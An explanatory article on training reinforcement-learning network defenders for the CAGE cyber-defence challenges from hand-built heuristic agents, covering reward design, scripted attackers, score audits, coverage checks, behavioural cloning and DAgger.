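# Training reinforcement-learning agents from hand-built heuristic agents in security settings

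## What hand-built and learned agents are, and where they are trained

An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and picks an action. In computer security, the surroundings are usually a network of machines, which a blue agent defends and a red agent attacks. A hand-built agent, or heuristic agent, follows rules written by people, such as "restore any host that raises an alert", where a host is a single machine on the network and restoring it means replacing its software with a clean copy. These rules do not change with experience. A learned agent contains adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, which an algorithm tunes while the agent practises. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises by trial and error. It acts and receives a score, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to better scores more likely.

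Companies already use hand-written rules to defend their networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, describe playbooks that automatically isolate or reinstall a machine when a known attack signature appears, and they know of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. The argument for learning is that playbooks are brittle, as Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) put it in *Beyond CAGE*, because they standardise only the decisions that somebody thought of in advance. Researchers have also combined the two approaches, using rules to give a learning agent a head start, in network defence, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and planning guard patrols.

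### One defender on a small network

CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition from 2022, is set on a factory network with 13 machines. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. The network has three sections, or subnets. The first contains five user machines, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running. Firewalls stop the user machines from connecting directly to the third subnet, so an intruder has to pass through the second. The attacker starts every game in control of one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it from that machine.

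The *state* is the complete condition of the network at a given moment, including which machines the attacker has scanned, entered or taken over. The defender receives only an *observation*, a limit that researchers call partial observation. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the observation as 52 bits, four for each machine. Two of the four bits record recent activity (nothing, a scan or a break-in), and two record the level of access that the attacker seems to have. The simulated staff, or green agents, sometimes set off false alarms by doing ordinary work, and some intrusions raise no alarm.

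Sources disagree about how much CAGE 2 hides from the defender. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, report that the simulator's default settings show the defender every action the attacker takes. They added adjustable detection rates and considered much lower values realistic: a 50% chance of noticing a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. This matters for hand-built defenders because a rule that waits for an alert won't respond to an intrusion that goes undetected.

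On each turn the defender takes one of 145 *actions*. Sleep does nothing, and Monitor sweeps the whole network for suspicious activity. The other 143 come from eleven kinds of action that can each target any of 13 machines. Analyse inspects a machine closely. Remove deletes the attacker's software, but fails once the attacker has root access (full administrator control). Restore works even then. The remaining eight kinds are decoys, which set up fake services that trap or delay an intruder. The first CAGE challenge used a network of the same size but fewer actions. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) lists four kinds of host-level action (analyse, terminate, restore and decoy), which make 54 actions across 13 machines when Sleep and Monitor are included.

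After each turn the simulator issues a *reward*, a single number. In CAGE 2 it is

reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − R − 10 × D

where H is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access, S is the number of servers on which it has root access, R is 1 if the defender used Restore on that turn, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" excuses the defender for the machine it cannot win back. The reward is therefore never positive, and zero is a perfect turn.

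Under this formula, restoring a server loses the defender one point, the same as leaving the attacker on it for one more turn, so a prompt Restore soon makes up for its penalty. Restoring an ordinary machine loses as much as leaving the attacker there for ten turns. But the attacker may use that machine to reach the operational server, where each turn of disruption loses ten points. A defender that considered only the next reward would misjudge this, which is why reinforcement learning aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) writes the return after step t as r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + ..., where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

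An *episode* is one complete game, after which the simulator resets to the starting position. Foley and Highnam trained their defenders in 100-step episodes, and the judges of the first two challenges scored entries on games of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

A *policy* maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. "Restore any host that raises an alert" is a policy, and so is a neural network with 52 inputs and 145 outputs. Since both take the same observation and return the same kind of action, an engineer can swap one for the other, compare their actions turn by turn, or train the network to choose the same actions as the rule.

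### How PPO trains a policy

The usual training algorithm here is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works on CAGE 2. The policy network assigns a probability to every action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so it occasionally tries an unlikely one. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return. After the agent has played a batch of turns, PPO compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, but it clips the update. With a clipping value of 0.2, there is no further gain from moving an action's probability more than 20% away from its old value. The agent then plays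 a new batch with the updated policy. Because the agent almost never draws an action whose probability is close to zero, it gathers almost no evidence about whether that action would have helped, which is important for anyone who wants to start from rules.

Tholl and colleagues also compared PPO with the deep Q-network (DQN), an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate. At the end of training, the best of 162 PPO configurations averaged −48.5 per episode, while the best of 486 DQN configurations averaged −107.7. The runs lasted only 150 episodes, perhaps too few for either algorithm to settle, but other teams on the CAGE challenges have also tended to prefer PPO.

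### CybORG and the later challenges

All of this runs on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. CybORG can emulate a network with real virtual machines, but most researchers use its simulator, which represents each machine as a set of variables and updates them after every action. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, built the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges on CybORG. The first challenge appeared in August 2021 and the second in April 2022. The third, in September 2022, used a network of drones, and the fourth, in February 2024, returned to an enterprise network in a much harder version.

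In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five blue agents share the defence. Four of them guard one security zone each, and the fifth guards all three zones of the headquarters. Some of them can exchange 8-bit messages. The simulator randomly assigns each zone one to six servers and three to ten user machines, so rules that name particular machines, which work in CAGE 2, are unreliable here. Episodes last 500 steps. Restore takes five steps, Remove takes three, and Analyse and placing a decoy take two each.

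The scoring also changed. Most penalties now arise when simulated staff cannot do their work, and their size depends on the phase of a military mission. In one operational zone, each failed piece of local work carries a penalty of one point early on and ten points while that zone's mission is active. Users cannot use a machine while it is being restored, so a defender that restores on every alert may cause the losses it is meant to prevent.

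Two details of the simulator can lower a scripted defender's score. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty that the official reward tables omit. They also found that it silently drops any order to an agent that is still busy with an earlier action, but still deducts the point if the dropped order was a Restore. KEEP, a learned defender with a public score of about −194, normally checks whether its agents are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP lost a further 99.6 points per episode, nearly all of it in penalties for Restores that never ran.

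### The scripted attackers

The attackers in these challenges are also hand-built agents. In CAGE 2, an attack on a machine follows a fixed sequence: find the machine, identify its services, exploit one of them, escalate to root access and, on the operational server, disrupt the service. The B_line script is given the network layout beforehand and takes a nearly optimal route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the network and tries to gain privileged access to every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a healthy network alone. Foley, Wang and colleagues plotted the first four moves of B_line and Meander and found the two scripts easy to tell apart.

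CAGE 4 uses a finite-state attacker that tracks its progress on each machine it knows. On each free turn it picks a machine at random and draws an action from a table of probabilities for that machine's current state. Rice and colleagues reproduce the table, which has eight rows. If the attacker has already mapped the surrounding subnet and scanned the machine, it launches an exploit with probability 0.75 and checks for decoys with probability 0.25. Once it has ordinary user access it always tries to escalate to root, where it is equally likely to halt services or degrade them. These random choices make it less predictable than B_line from one turn to the next, although the table still determines all of its behaviour.

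### Why learning from scratch is slow

A learner with no head start begins with random weights and acts more or less at random. In the organisers' reference results for CAGE 2, which Wolk and colleagues reprint, a defender that chose its actions at random averaged −727 over 100 steps against B_line, while a trained PPO defender averaged −30. A learner that starts from nothing therefore begins somewhere near −727. It also has a poor signal to learn from, because it has 145 actions to try and the damage from a bad choice may show up only many turns later, when the attacker reaches a server. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) likewise complain, in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, that the agent has to carry out harmful actions to find out that they are harmful.

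Training an agent on a live network would cause intolerable harm and take too long. Oesch and colleagues say it requires thousands to millions of games, each from a fresh start. Emulation is also slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an emulated network with a handful of machines where one episode took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years. Agents are therefore trained in simulators, where a disastrous episode does no damage and uses only computing time. A head start in a simulator saves time, but the argument that it reduces harm applies fully only if the agent keeps learning after deployment.

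The head start from hand-built rules can also cause problems in training. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that a network often has several workable defences. If the rules encode one and the rewards favour another, the learner has to unlearn part of what it took from the rules, and training may become unstable while it does.

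### The roles a hand-built agent can play

How much a learner takes over from the rules depends on how engineers use them. When the hand-built agent is a *teacher*, it recommends actions in the situations the learner meets, and the training algorithm turns each recommendation into a signal, such as a bonus for agreement. (Teachers can also be learned agents. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah used one trained by reinforcement learning.) When the hand-built agent is a *starting policy*, it supplies the learner's initial behaviour. Engineers train the network to imitate the rules, then let reinforcement learning alter it without using the rules again.

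A hand-built agent can also be a *source of recorded episodes*. It plays many games, and the logs become training data for a learner that never interacts with it. These logs need careful handling because the official CAGE 4 record shows a dropped order as a Sleep. A learner that copied the record would see a Sleep where the hand-built agent had ordered a Restore.

In methods that treat security as a game, engineers keep a *strategy pool* for each side and train each new strategy as a best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. The first strategies in the pool can be hand-written. A hand-written rule can also remain in the finished system as a *permanent component*. For example, Foley, Wang and colleagues built a defender with two learned specialists, one for each of two attackers, and wrote a rule to choose between them. If the attacker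 scans two different machines within the first four steps, the rule identifies it as Meander.

The remaining role is *training opponent*, which B_line and Meander play in nearly every study on CAGE 2. A training opponent determines which situations the defender practises, although it recommends no actions and the defender never imitates it. This can leave a blind spot, a situation that the defender handles badly because its training never covered it. Foley and Highnam trained one defender against each script on the first challenge, then swapped the opponents. The defender trained against B_line averaged −10.8 against B_line and −61.1 against Meander, while the one trained against Meander averaged −7.1 against Meander and −38.5 against B_line. Wolk and colleagues later tested their own defenders, most of which had trained against both scripts, on an attacker that none of them had met. Scores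 fell even though the new attacker was less efficient than the familiar ones, so the drop is hard to attribute to a stronger attacker.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how often a policy reaches the states, and takes the actions, that a good policy would need. Suppose a hand-built defender plays 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, giving 100,000 recorded turns. Let n(s) be the number of turns the defender spends in state s, and n(s, a) the number in which it takes action a in that state. If the attacker has root access to the operational server on 40 turns, and the defender restores that server every time, then n(s) and n(s, Restore) are both 40, and the count for every other action in that state is zero. The log therefore has data on restoring the server in that state but none on the alternatives. If the defender never reaches a state, n(s) is zero and the log has no data on any action there.

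The simplest measure of coverage is the share of the state-action pairs a good policy would use that appear in the log at least once. If a good defender relied on 50 such pairs and 30 of them appeared in the log, coverage would be 60%. The measure is limited to these pairs because no agent could visit every possible one. With three activity levels and four access levels for each of 13 machines, the CAGE 2 observation has about 107 trillion possible values on paper, though many of them could never occur in play. In practice, nobody has the ideal list of pairs, so researchers use a substitute, such as the choices of the best defender they can find.

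Under partial observation, several true states can produce the same observation. A log usually records only what the defender observed, so an observation may appear many times in the log even if the defender rarely encountered one of the states that produce it.

A defender whose only response is Restore has thin coverage because it can issue only 13 of the 145 orders, one for each machine, plus whatever it does while idle. It never sets any of the 104 decoys. A narrow opponent also reduces coverage, because it leaves whole regions of the network quiet. This fits a result from Foley, Wang and colleagues, who gave their learners a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations whose outcome the learner could not yet predict. The bonus helped the defender trained against B_line, which takes a single direct route, but not the one trained against Meander, an attacker that had already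 forced it to defend the network more widely.

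## Writing the hand-built agent and checking that it is fit to teach

A defender that only restores machines takes one line to write, but a more capable one needs several responses, an order of priority and some memory of past alerts. Rice and colleagues wrote a few such defenders as controls for their CAGE 4 experiments. One, R2, analyses a machine after its first alert and restores it after the second, or as soon as it finds a file confirmed as malware. R2d follows the same rules but uses its idle turns to put a decoy on each server that lacks one. The six rules below extend this pattern to a small CAGE-style network.

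```
Memory for each host h: alerts[h] = 0, analysed[h] = no, decoy[h] = no
Ignore any host that Restore cannot clean.

Each turn, add 1 to alerts[h] for every host h with a new alert.
Then obey the first rule that applies (servers before other hosts):

1  IF the last action is still running           -> send no order
2  IF the attacker seems to have root on h       -> Restore(h)
3  IF the attacker seems to have user access     -> Remove(h)
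4  IF alerts[h] >= 2                             -> Restore(h)
5  IF alerts[h] = 1 and analysed[h] = no         -> Analyse(h)
6  IF h is a server and decoy[h] = no            -> Decoy(h)
   OTHERWISE                                     -> Monitor

After Analyse(h):            analysed[h] = yes
After Decoy(h):              decoy[h] = yes
After Remove(h), Restore(h): alerts[h] = 0, analysed[h] = no
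After Restore(h), also:      decoy[h] = no
```

Suppose a user machine raises one alert. Under rule 5, the defender responds with Analyse. If Analyse finds an intruder with ordinary access, the defender uses Remove on the next turn, under rule 3. If it finds nothing, the defender goes back to placing decoys but remembers the alert, and a second alert triggers a Restore even if it comes fifty turns later.

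Rule 1 concerns the simulator rather than the attacker. It never applies in CAGE 2, where every action finishes in one turn, but it matters in CAGE 4. Another of Rice and colleagues' controls, a decoy-heavy defender called R4tn, sent orders in some of their runs without waiting for earlier ones to finish. It ordered about 773 decoys per episode. Only about 204 of them were put in place, but it recorded the rest as done too.

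Rules 2 and 4 assume that a restored machine stays clean for a while. Whether it does depends on the attack script. Wolk and colleagues explain that Meander keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and doesn't attack them again, even after losing them, unless its latest exploit failed. One Restore can therefore secure a machine for the rest of the game, though few real intruders would behave this way.

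Rule 3 works only if there is a gap between the attacker breaking in and gaining root access. In CAGE 2 that gap can be a single turn, because escalation never fails after a successful exploit, and some exploits give root immediately, which leaves no gap at all. The rule also has a bug that is an easy mistake to make. It clears the alert count even when Remove fails, so the defender loses the evidence of the intrusion while the intruder is still there.

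Rules 4 and 5 assume that an intruder triggers more alerts than the staff do. Rice and colleagues tested how well remembered alerts indicate an intrusion in CAGE 4, using a rule that flagged a machine after any suspicious event and kept the flag until the defender acted. Against the standard attacker, the rule had flags on 38% of machines at a typical moment. The attacker was present on only 28.5% of the flagged machines, about 1.4 times the rate for all machines, and the flags missed nearly half of the intrusions. A defender that restored a machine on its first alert would mostly be restoring machines that were not compromised.

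Rule 6 assumes that the attacker chooses targets by the services they appear to offer and can't quickly spot a fake. This assumption is fairly accurate in CAGE 2. A decoy takes the defender one turn to set up, and Kiely and colleagues report that the attacker usually needs at least two to realise its mistake. But some decoys do nothing on some operating systems, so the rule also needs a table of which decoys work on which machines.

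### The CAGE 2 baselines

Wolk and colleagues reprint the scores that the organisers of CAGE 2 published for four simple defenders. The heuristic defender uses only the Restore action and looks only at the previous observation. Each column gives the average reward for one attacker and game length, and the total also includes games against the Sleep attacker.

| Defender | Total | B_line, 30 turns | Meander, 30 | B_line, 50 | Meander, 50 | B_line, 100 | Meander, 100 |
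|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −95.47 | −8.75 | −7.31 | −14.92 | −12.04 | −30.19 | −22.21 |
| Restore-only heuristic | −823.89 | −58.33 | −44.29 | −93.05 | −85.75 | −184.34 | −192.63 |
| Random actions | −2015.61 | −154.06 | −33.43 | −347.10 | −171.49 | −726.92 | −566.41 |
| Sleep (no action) | −3112.20 | −218.65 | −39.31 | −480.17 | −267.60 | −1134.03 | −972.43 |

The Restore-only rule is far better than doing nothing over a long game. But in a 30-turn game against Meander, it scored worse than both the random defender and the one that did nothing. Meander spends the early turns on user machines, where a Restore takes ten turns to make up the points it loses.

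Subtracting the six columns from the total gives the rule's score against the Sleep attacker, −165.5 over 180 turns. Only Restore can lose points in those games, so the rule must have restored a machine on about 92% of turns with nobody attacking. As a check, the same subtraction gives the random defender a penalty of 16.2, and it should pick Restore about 16 times in 180 turns. False alarms could cause the rule's restores, as could repeated attempts to clean the one machine that the attacker can't lose. Almost every defender that teams entered in the competition scored zero in the same games.

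The heuristic that PPO beat was therefore a very crude rule, and CAGE 2 offers no better comparison. Of the eighteen entries that Kiely and colleagues describe, only one used no deep neural network, and it was a tree search that ran too slowly to finish the evaluation. No entry relied on a careful set of rules alone, though the winner combined a rule-based part with learned policies.

The crude rule's one advantage was that its score hardly changed when the network did. It restores something on nearly every turn, so it depends little on knowledge of the network. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of some machines, the heuristic's total stayed within a few percent of its old value. The losses of their two ensembles, which take a vote among many PPO policies, grew by 155% to 213%. Even so, the worst total that any of their learned defenders recorded on a changed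 network was −255.6, far better than the heuristic's.

In Wiebe's (2023) *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learned teams outscored a hand-built team across several network sizes and attacker goals, even though the hand-built team had better information. The hand-built team monitored the network until a detector, which the learned teams lacked, identified a malicious process, and then it always restored the affected machine. One likely reason for the result is the penalty for Restore, which in Wiebe's simulator ranged from 0.1 for a user machine to 10 for an operational one. The hand-built team incurred this penalty every time it responded, while a learned team could discover that using Remove early enough led to a smaller penalty.

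### CAGE 4, where heuristics finished ahead

In CAGE 4 the order was reversed. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) presents KEEP, the learned defender from the previous section. KEEP represents the network as a graph, with machines as nodes and their communications as edges, so the same trained policy can defend networks of different sizes. The paper describes KEEP as the highest-scoring "non-heuristic policy" on CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues, who checked the final leaderboard, report that it came fifth of 14 with −193.68. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593, so all three entries prevented most of the damage.

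If King and colleagues are right, the four entries above KEEP all used heuristics in some form, possibly mixed with learned parts. None of the four teams released code or a trained model, so nobody else can rerun their defenders or read their rules. The winning team did describe one detail of its design in the organisers' paper on the competition, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues. Its defender kept an alert flag on a machine until it had used Restore or Remove there. CAGE 4 reports an event only on the turn when it happens, and a defender can't respond during a five-step Restore, so without a memory it loses any alert that arrives then. H-MARL Expert, a defender that came out after the competition and would have placed third with −129.53, keeps a similar record.

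The winner may also have restored less often. KEEP finished 80 points behind the winner, and it uses Restore about 77 times per episode, losing a point each time. A rule set that used Restore sparingly could have closed much of that gap without catching intruders any better. This is a guess, since the leaderboard doesn't list each entry's actions.

### What the CAGE 4 score measures

In an audit, Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained models. They recorded the orders, the actions that ran and, for KEEP, which machines the attacker held. The reruns confirmed both published scores, but those scores measure several things besides skill at stopping an attack.

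Restore penalties account for 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL Expert's. The two defenders finished about 51 points apart in the paired runs, and 40 of those points come from the difference in Restore penalties.

Scores also depend heavily on chance. The official script fixes the random numbers that build the network, but not those the policy uses to draw its actions. KEEP's action draws produced 89% of the variation between its episodes, and two runs of the same policy on the same 100 networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. KEEP's episode scores have a standard deviation of about 63 points, so the standard error of a mean over n episodes is 63/√n, or 6.3 points for the usual 100. If the two leading entries were equally noisy, it would take about 1,500 episodes each to tell apart their scores, which differ by only 4.65 points. The order of first and second place therefore means very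 little, but the 80-point gap between the winner and KEEP is much too large for noise of this size to explain.

How the evaluator picks actions from the policy and which attacker it faces affect the score even more. KEEP averages −187 when it draws actions from its probabilities and −552 when it always takes the most probable one. Rice and colleagues also wrote a harsher attacker script, Wrecker, that keeps returning to machines where it already has root, and KEEP scored −1,116 against it.

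The audit then examined the leaderboard and four published papers that compare new defenders or attackers with KEEP or H-MARL, and it undermines several of those comparisons. ACDZero, a tree-search defender, scored −150 to KEEP's −194. Its paper also claims that 71% of its recoveries were correct, compared with 61% of KEEP's, but doesn't define "correct". Rice and colleagues found that 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct if the attacker had to be on the machine, and 71.6% if an earlier alert was enough, so the claimed advantage could come entirely from the definition.

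The Expert version of H-MARL scores slightly higher than both variants of HC-MARL, a hierarchical team of learned defenders. HC-MARL's apparent lead of 35 to 50 points is over a weaker version of H-MARL. HC-MARL also used seven agents, while the competition has five. The HC-MARL paper reports more than 227 Restores per episode, which would lose more than 146 points under the official rules, yet it gives one variant's total score as −146.

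Another weakness of the leaderboard is that the official script adds up the rewards returned by each entry's own code, so an entry could raise its score by leaving out some penalties. Rice and colleagues don't report that any team did this, but nobody can rule it out without the winners' code.

### Why a high score does not make a good teacher

In one of the audit's experiments, Rice and colleagues tested two versions of a rule that overruled KEEP whenever one of KEEP's agents was responsible for a machine that the attacker really held, and ordered a Restore on that machine. The pair scored −520 when the rule sent its orders even while the agent was busy, and −193 when it waited until the agent was free. The actions that ran were identical in all 100 episodes, and the 327-point difference came entirely from penalties for orders that the simulator had discarded. A learner that copied the executed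 actions would therefore have learned the same thing from either version.

The opposite mistake, trusting a narrow agent because it scores well, is probably more common. B_line takes nearly the same route every time, so a short script that places the right decoys along that route could score very well against it. Such a script would seldom encounter an intruder on any other server. A perfect score makes this worse, because a defender that never lets the attacker get root access on a new machine has no example in its log of how to recover one. The learner will make mistakes that its teacher didn't, and will then need those missing examples.

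Agents with similar scores can also behave quite differently. Kiely and colleagues compared the action choices of the top CAGE 2 entries and found that the winner mostly analysed machines and removed intruders, while the next two relied on decoys, though all three scored within three points of one another. A learner would have been taught very different behaviour depending on which of these agents it was trained from.

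### Checks to run before training

The hand-built agent's designers should test it against every available attacker separately, and compare each result with doing nothing and with acting at random. A total score can hide failures, as it does for the Restore-only rule, whose total is well ahead of random play even though it lost 165 points to an attacker that never moved. The designers should also test each version of the rules on the same random networks, and run enough episodes for the standard error to be well below the difference they care about. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues tested the best CAGE 4 entries against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but those results don't appear on the public leaderboard. Scripted attackers like these still won't show how the rules fare against an attacker that adapts to them.

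A count of the states visited shows where the agent has had no practice. Most complete observations in a CAGE 2 log will appear only once, so a coarser count is more useful. With 13 machines and four levels of attacker access, the designers can draw a grid of 52 cells and enter the number of turns the agent spent in each. An empty cell for root access on the operational server means that the log has no examples of the most damaging situation in the game. Since the simulator knows the true state, the designers can make one grid from what the defender observed and another from the true state. If a cell is empty in the first grid but filled in the second, the attacker had that level of access to that machine without the defender noticing.

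A histogram of the agent's actions against each attacker shows habits that aren't visible in the score. It would have exposed the Restore-only rule at once. It should count orders and executed actions separately, because R4tn's 773 decoy orders and 204 working decoys would give very different impressions of the same defender. It should also list the actions the agent never takes, since a learner that starts from the rules will at first have little reason to try them. A histogram can't show *when* the agent chose each action, though. Kiely and colleagues warn that two CAGE 2 entries with similar charts may have behaved differently in any given situation.

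The remaining check is whether the rules use information that the learner won't have, because a learner that sees only alerts can't be expected to reproduce decisions that depended on the true state of the machines. Wiebe's detector is an obvious case. Another is RT, a control that Rice and colleagues allowed to see the true state of every machine. RT only restores, yet it scored −275 against Wrecker, compared with −1,116 for KEEP. Both sent about 74 Restores per episode, but RT chose its targets using the true state. When a similar rule supervised KEEP against Wrecker, it raised the score from −1,116 to −874 if it could see the true state, but only to −1,081 if it had to rely on alerts. The second improvement is small enough to be chance.

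The six rules above contain a less obvious case. They count past alerts, while a network that sees only the current observation has no such count. The same observation can lead the rules to restore a machine on one occasion and analyse it on another, and the learner has no way to tell the two apart. The designers can measure the problem from the log. Let n(o, a) be the number of turns on which the learner would have seen observation o and the rules chose action a, and let N be the total number of turns. The largest share of the rules' choices that a memoryless learner could match is

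ceiling = (1/N) × Σ over o of [ max over a of n(o, a) ]

If one observation appears 100 times, with 60 Restores and 40 Analyses, the learner can match at most 60 of those actions. The calculation should include only observations that recur, because one that appears once always looks perfectly predictable. When the ceiling is low, the usual remedies are to add the missing counts to the learner's input, give the learner a memory, or rewrite the rules so that they don't use those counts. The same applies to rule 1, because CAGE 4's documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is still busy.

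### When to use the rules and skip learning

Sometimes these checks will show that the rules are good enough without training a learned agent. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* lists the cost of developing teams of learned agents as a drawback of the approach. The results of training can also vary widely. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its published code, changing only the random seed, and it scored −190, −219 and −317. A team that already had the winning CAGE 4 rules, which scored −114, would have had little reason to train KEEP instead. Rules are also easier to inspect, and they may suit a network that changes too often for retraining to keep up.

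Speed shouldn't be the deciding factor. Wolk and colleagues timed the Restore-only rule at 6 microseconds per decision and their slowest learned defender at 28 milliseconds, both fast enough for this work.

A useful test is to run the rules twice, once with ordinary observations and once with the true state. If the rules do badly with the first and well with the second, the defender mainly needs better detection, and training a new policy on the same poor alerts may not help much. If they do badly even with the true state, the responses are at fault, and a learner has room to find better ones. A learner also has room to improve on the rules when a plain PPO defender beats them by a wide margin, as it did in CAGE 2. In that case the rules may still be worth copying as a starting point, provided that the learner can stop using their worst responses.

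## Training a learner to copy the hand-built agent

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to start a learner from a hand-built agent. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict, from the defender's observations, the action the hand-built agent took.

Engineers first run the hand-built agent in the simulator and save each observation and the action the agent chose. In CAGE 4, they should leave out turns when the agent was still carrying out an earlier action. They should also set aside some complete episodes for testing, because neighbouring turns in an episode are so similar that testing on randomly chosen turns would overstate the learner's accuracy.

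They then adjust the network's weights, θ, to minimise the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i)

Here N is the number of recorded turns, and π_θ(a_i | o_i) is the probability the network gives to the recorded action a_i after seeing observation o_i. A turn adds 0.105 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Common actions dominate the average. If the rules choose Monitor on 95 of 100 turns, a network that always predicts Monitor is 95% accurate but useless as a defender, so engineers need to check the accuracy for each action separately.

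Finally, they load the weights into PPO and continue training on the simulator's reward. Without this step, the learner is unlikely to beat its teacher. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that cloning assumes the teacher acts optimally, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) adds that an imitator is not designed to outperform the expert it copies. For example, a perfect clone of the Restore-only heuristic from CAGE 2 would restore healthy machines as often as the original does.

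Cloning can make the teacher's actions so probable that PPO rarely tries others afterwards. Hand-written rules usually give one action per situation, so the cloning loss keeps falling as the probability of that action approaches 1. If the clone gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among the other 144 actions in CAGE 2, PPO will try any particular alternative about once in 144,000 turns. Engineers can stop the cloning early, or train the network towards a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. At 0.9, PPO tries each alternative about once in 1,440 turns, but the defender departs from the rules on one turn in ten.

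### Why small errors grow

A clone that agrees with its teacher on 99% of recorded turns sounds nearly perfect. But one wrong action can take it into a situation that the teacher never got into. The log has no examples of what to do there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. This is known as compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work:

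J(clone) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode, T is the number of turns, and ε is the probability that the clone's action differs from the teacher's in the states the *teacher* visits. The cost of a single turn must lie between 0 and 1, so for a CAGE defender one would divide each turn's penalty by the largest possible penalty. T is squared because the clone has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T turns.

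With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100. The clone can lose at most 100 points over 100 turns, so the bound allows it to fail completely. This is the worst case, but Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which a clone does that badly. A milder example is a clone that loses one point on the turn of its first mistake and on every turn afterwards. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each turn, about 63% of its episodes contain a mistake, and it loses 37 points per episode on average. If each mistake lost a point only on the turn it was made, the average loss would be one point.

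Recording more demonstrations doesn't fix the problem if they resemble the ones already recorded. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. The clone kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the human's laps were all much alike. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its clone had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often stayed stuck there.

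### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The learner plays, and the teacher labels each state the learner reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there.

```
Start with an empty dataset D.
For round i = 1, 2, ..., N:
    Play several episodes. On each turn, the teacher acts with
        probability b_i and the current learner acts otherwise.
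    In every state visited, ask the teacher for its action.
    Add each (state, teacher's action) pair to D.
    Train a new learner on the whole of D.
Return the learner that does best in validation episodes.
```

In the first round b is 1, so the dataset begins as an ordinary cloning log. Afterwards b can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually. After enough rounds, some learner in the sequence satisfies

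J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode *if the teacher takes over on the next turn*. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 1 when u = 1 and 5 when u = 5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode even with the teacher back in charge, u may be 100, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

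The two bounds use different error rates. In DAgger's bound, ε is the error rate on the states that the learners visit during training. These states are more varied than those in a cloning log and probably harder to label correctly, so a network that reaches 1% error on the log may not reach it on them. The value of u depends on how well the teacher recovers from mistakes. It stays small if the script restores a lost server on its next turn, but grows if the script stops tracking an intrusion after a failed Remove, as the six-rule defender in the previous section does.

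In the racing game, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the learner travelled an average distance of 2,980 when it took full control from the second round, and 3,030 when the teacher's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect the first figure was lower because the learner, with full control early on, filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in one place. A poor early defender could similarly fill the dataset with examples of networks it has already lost.

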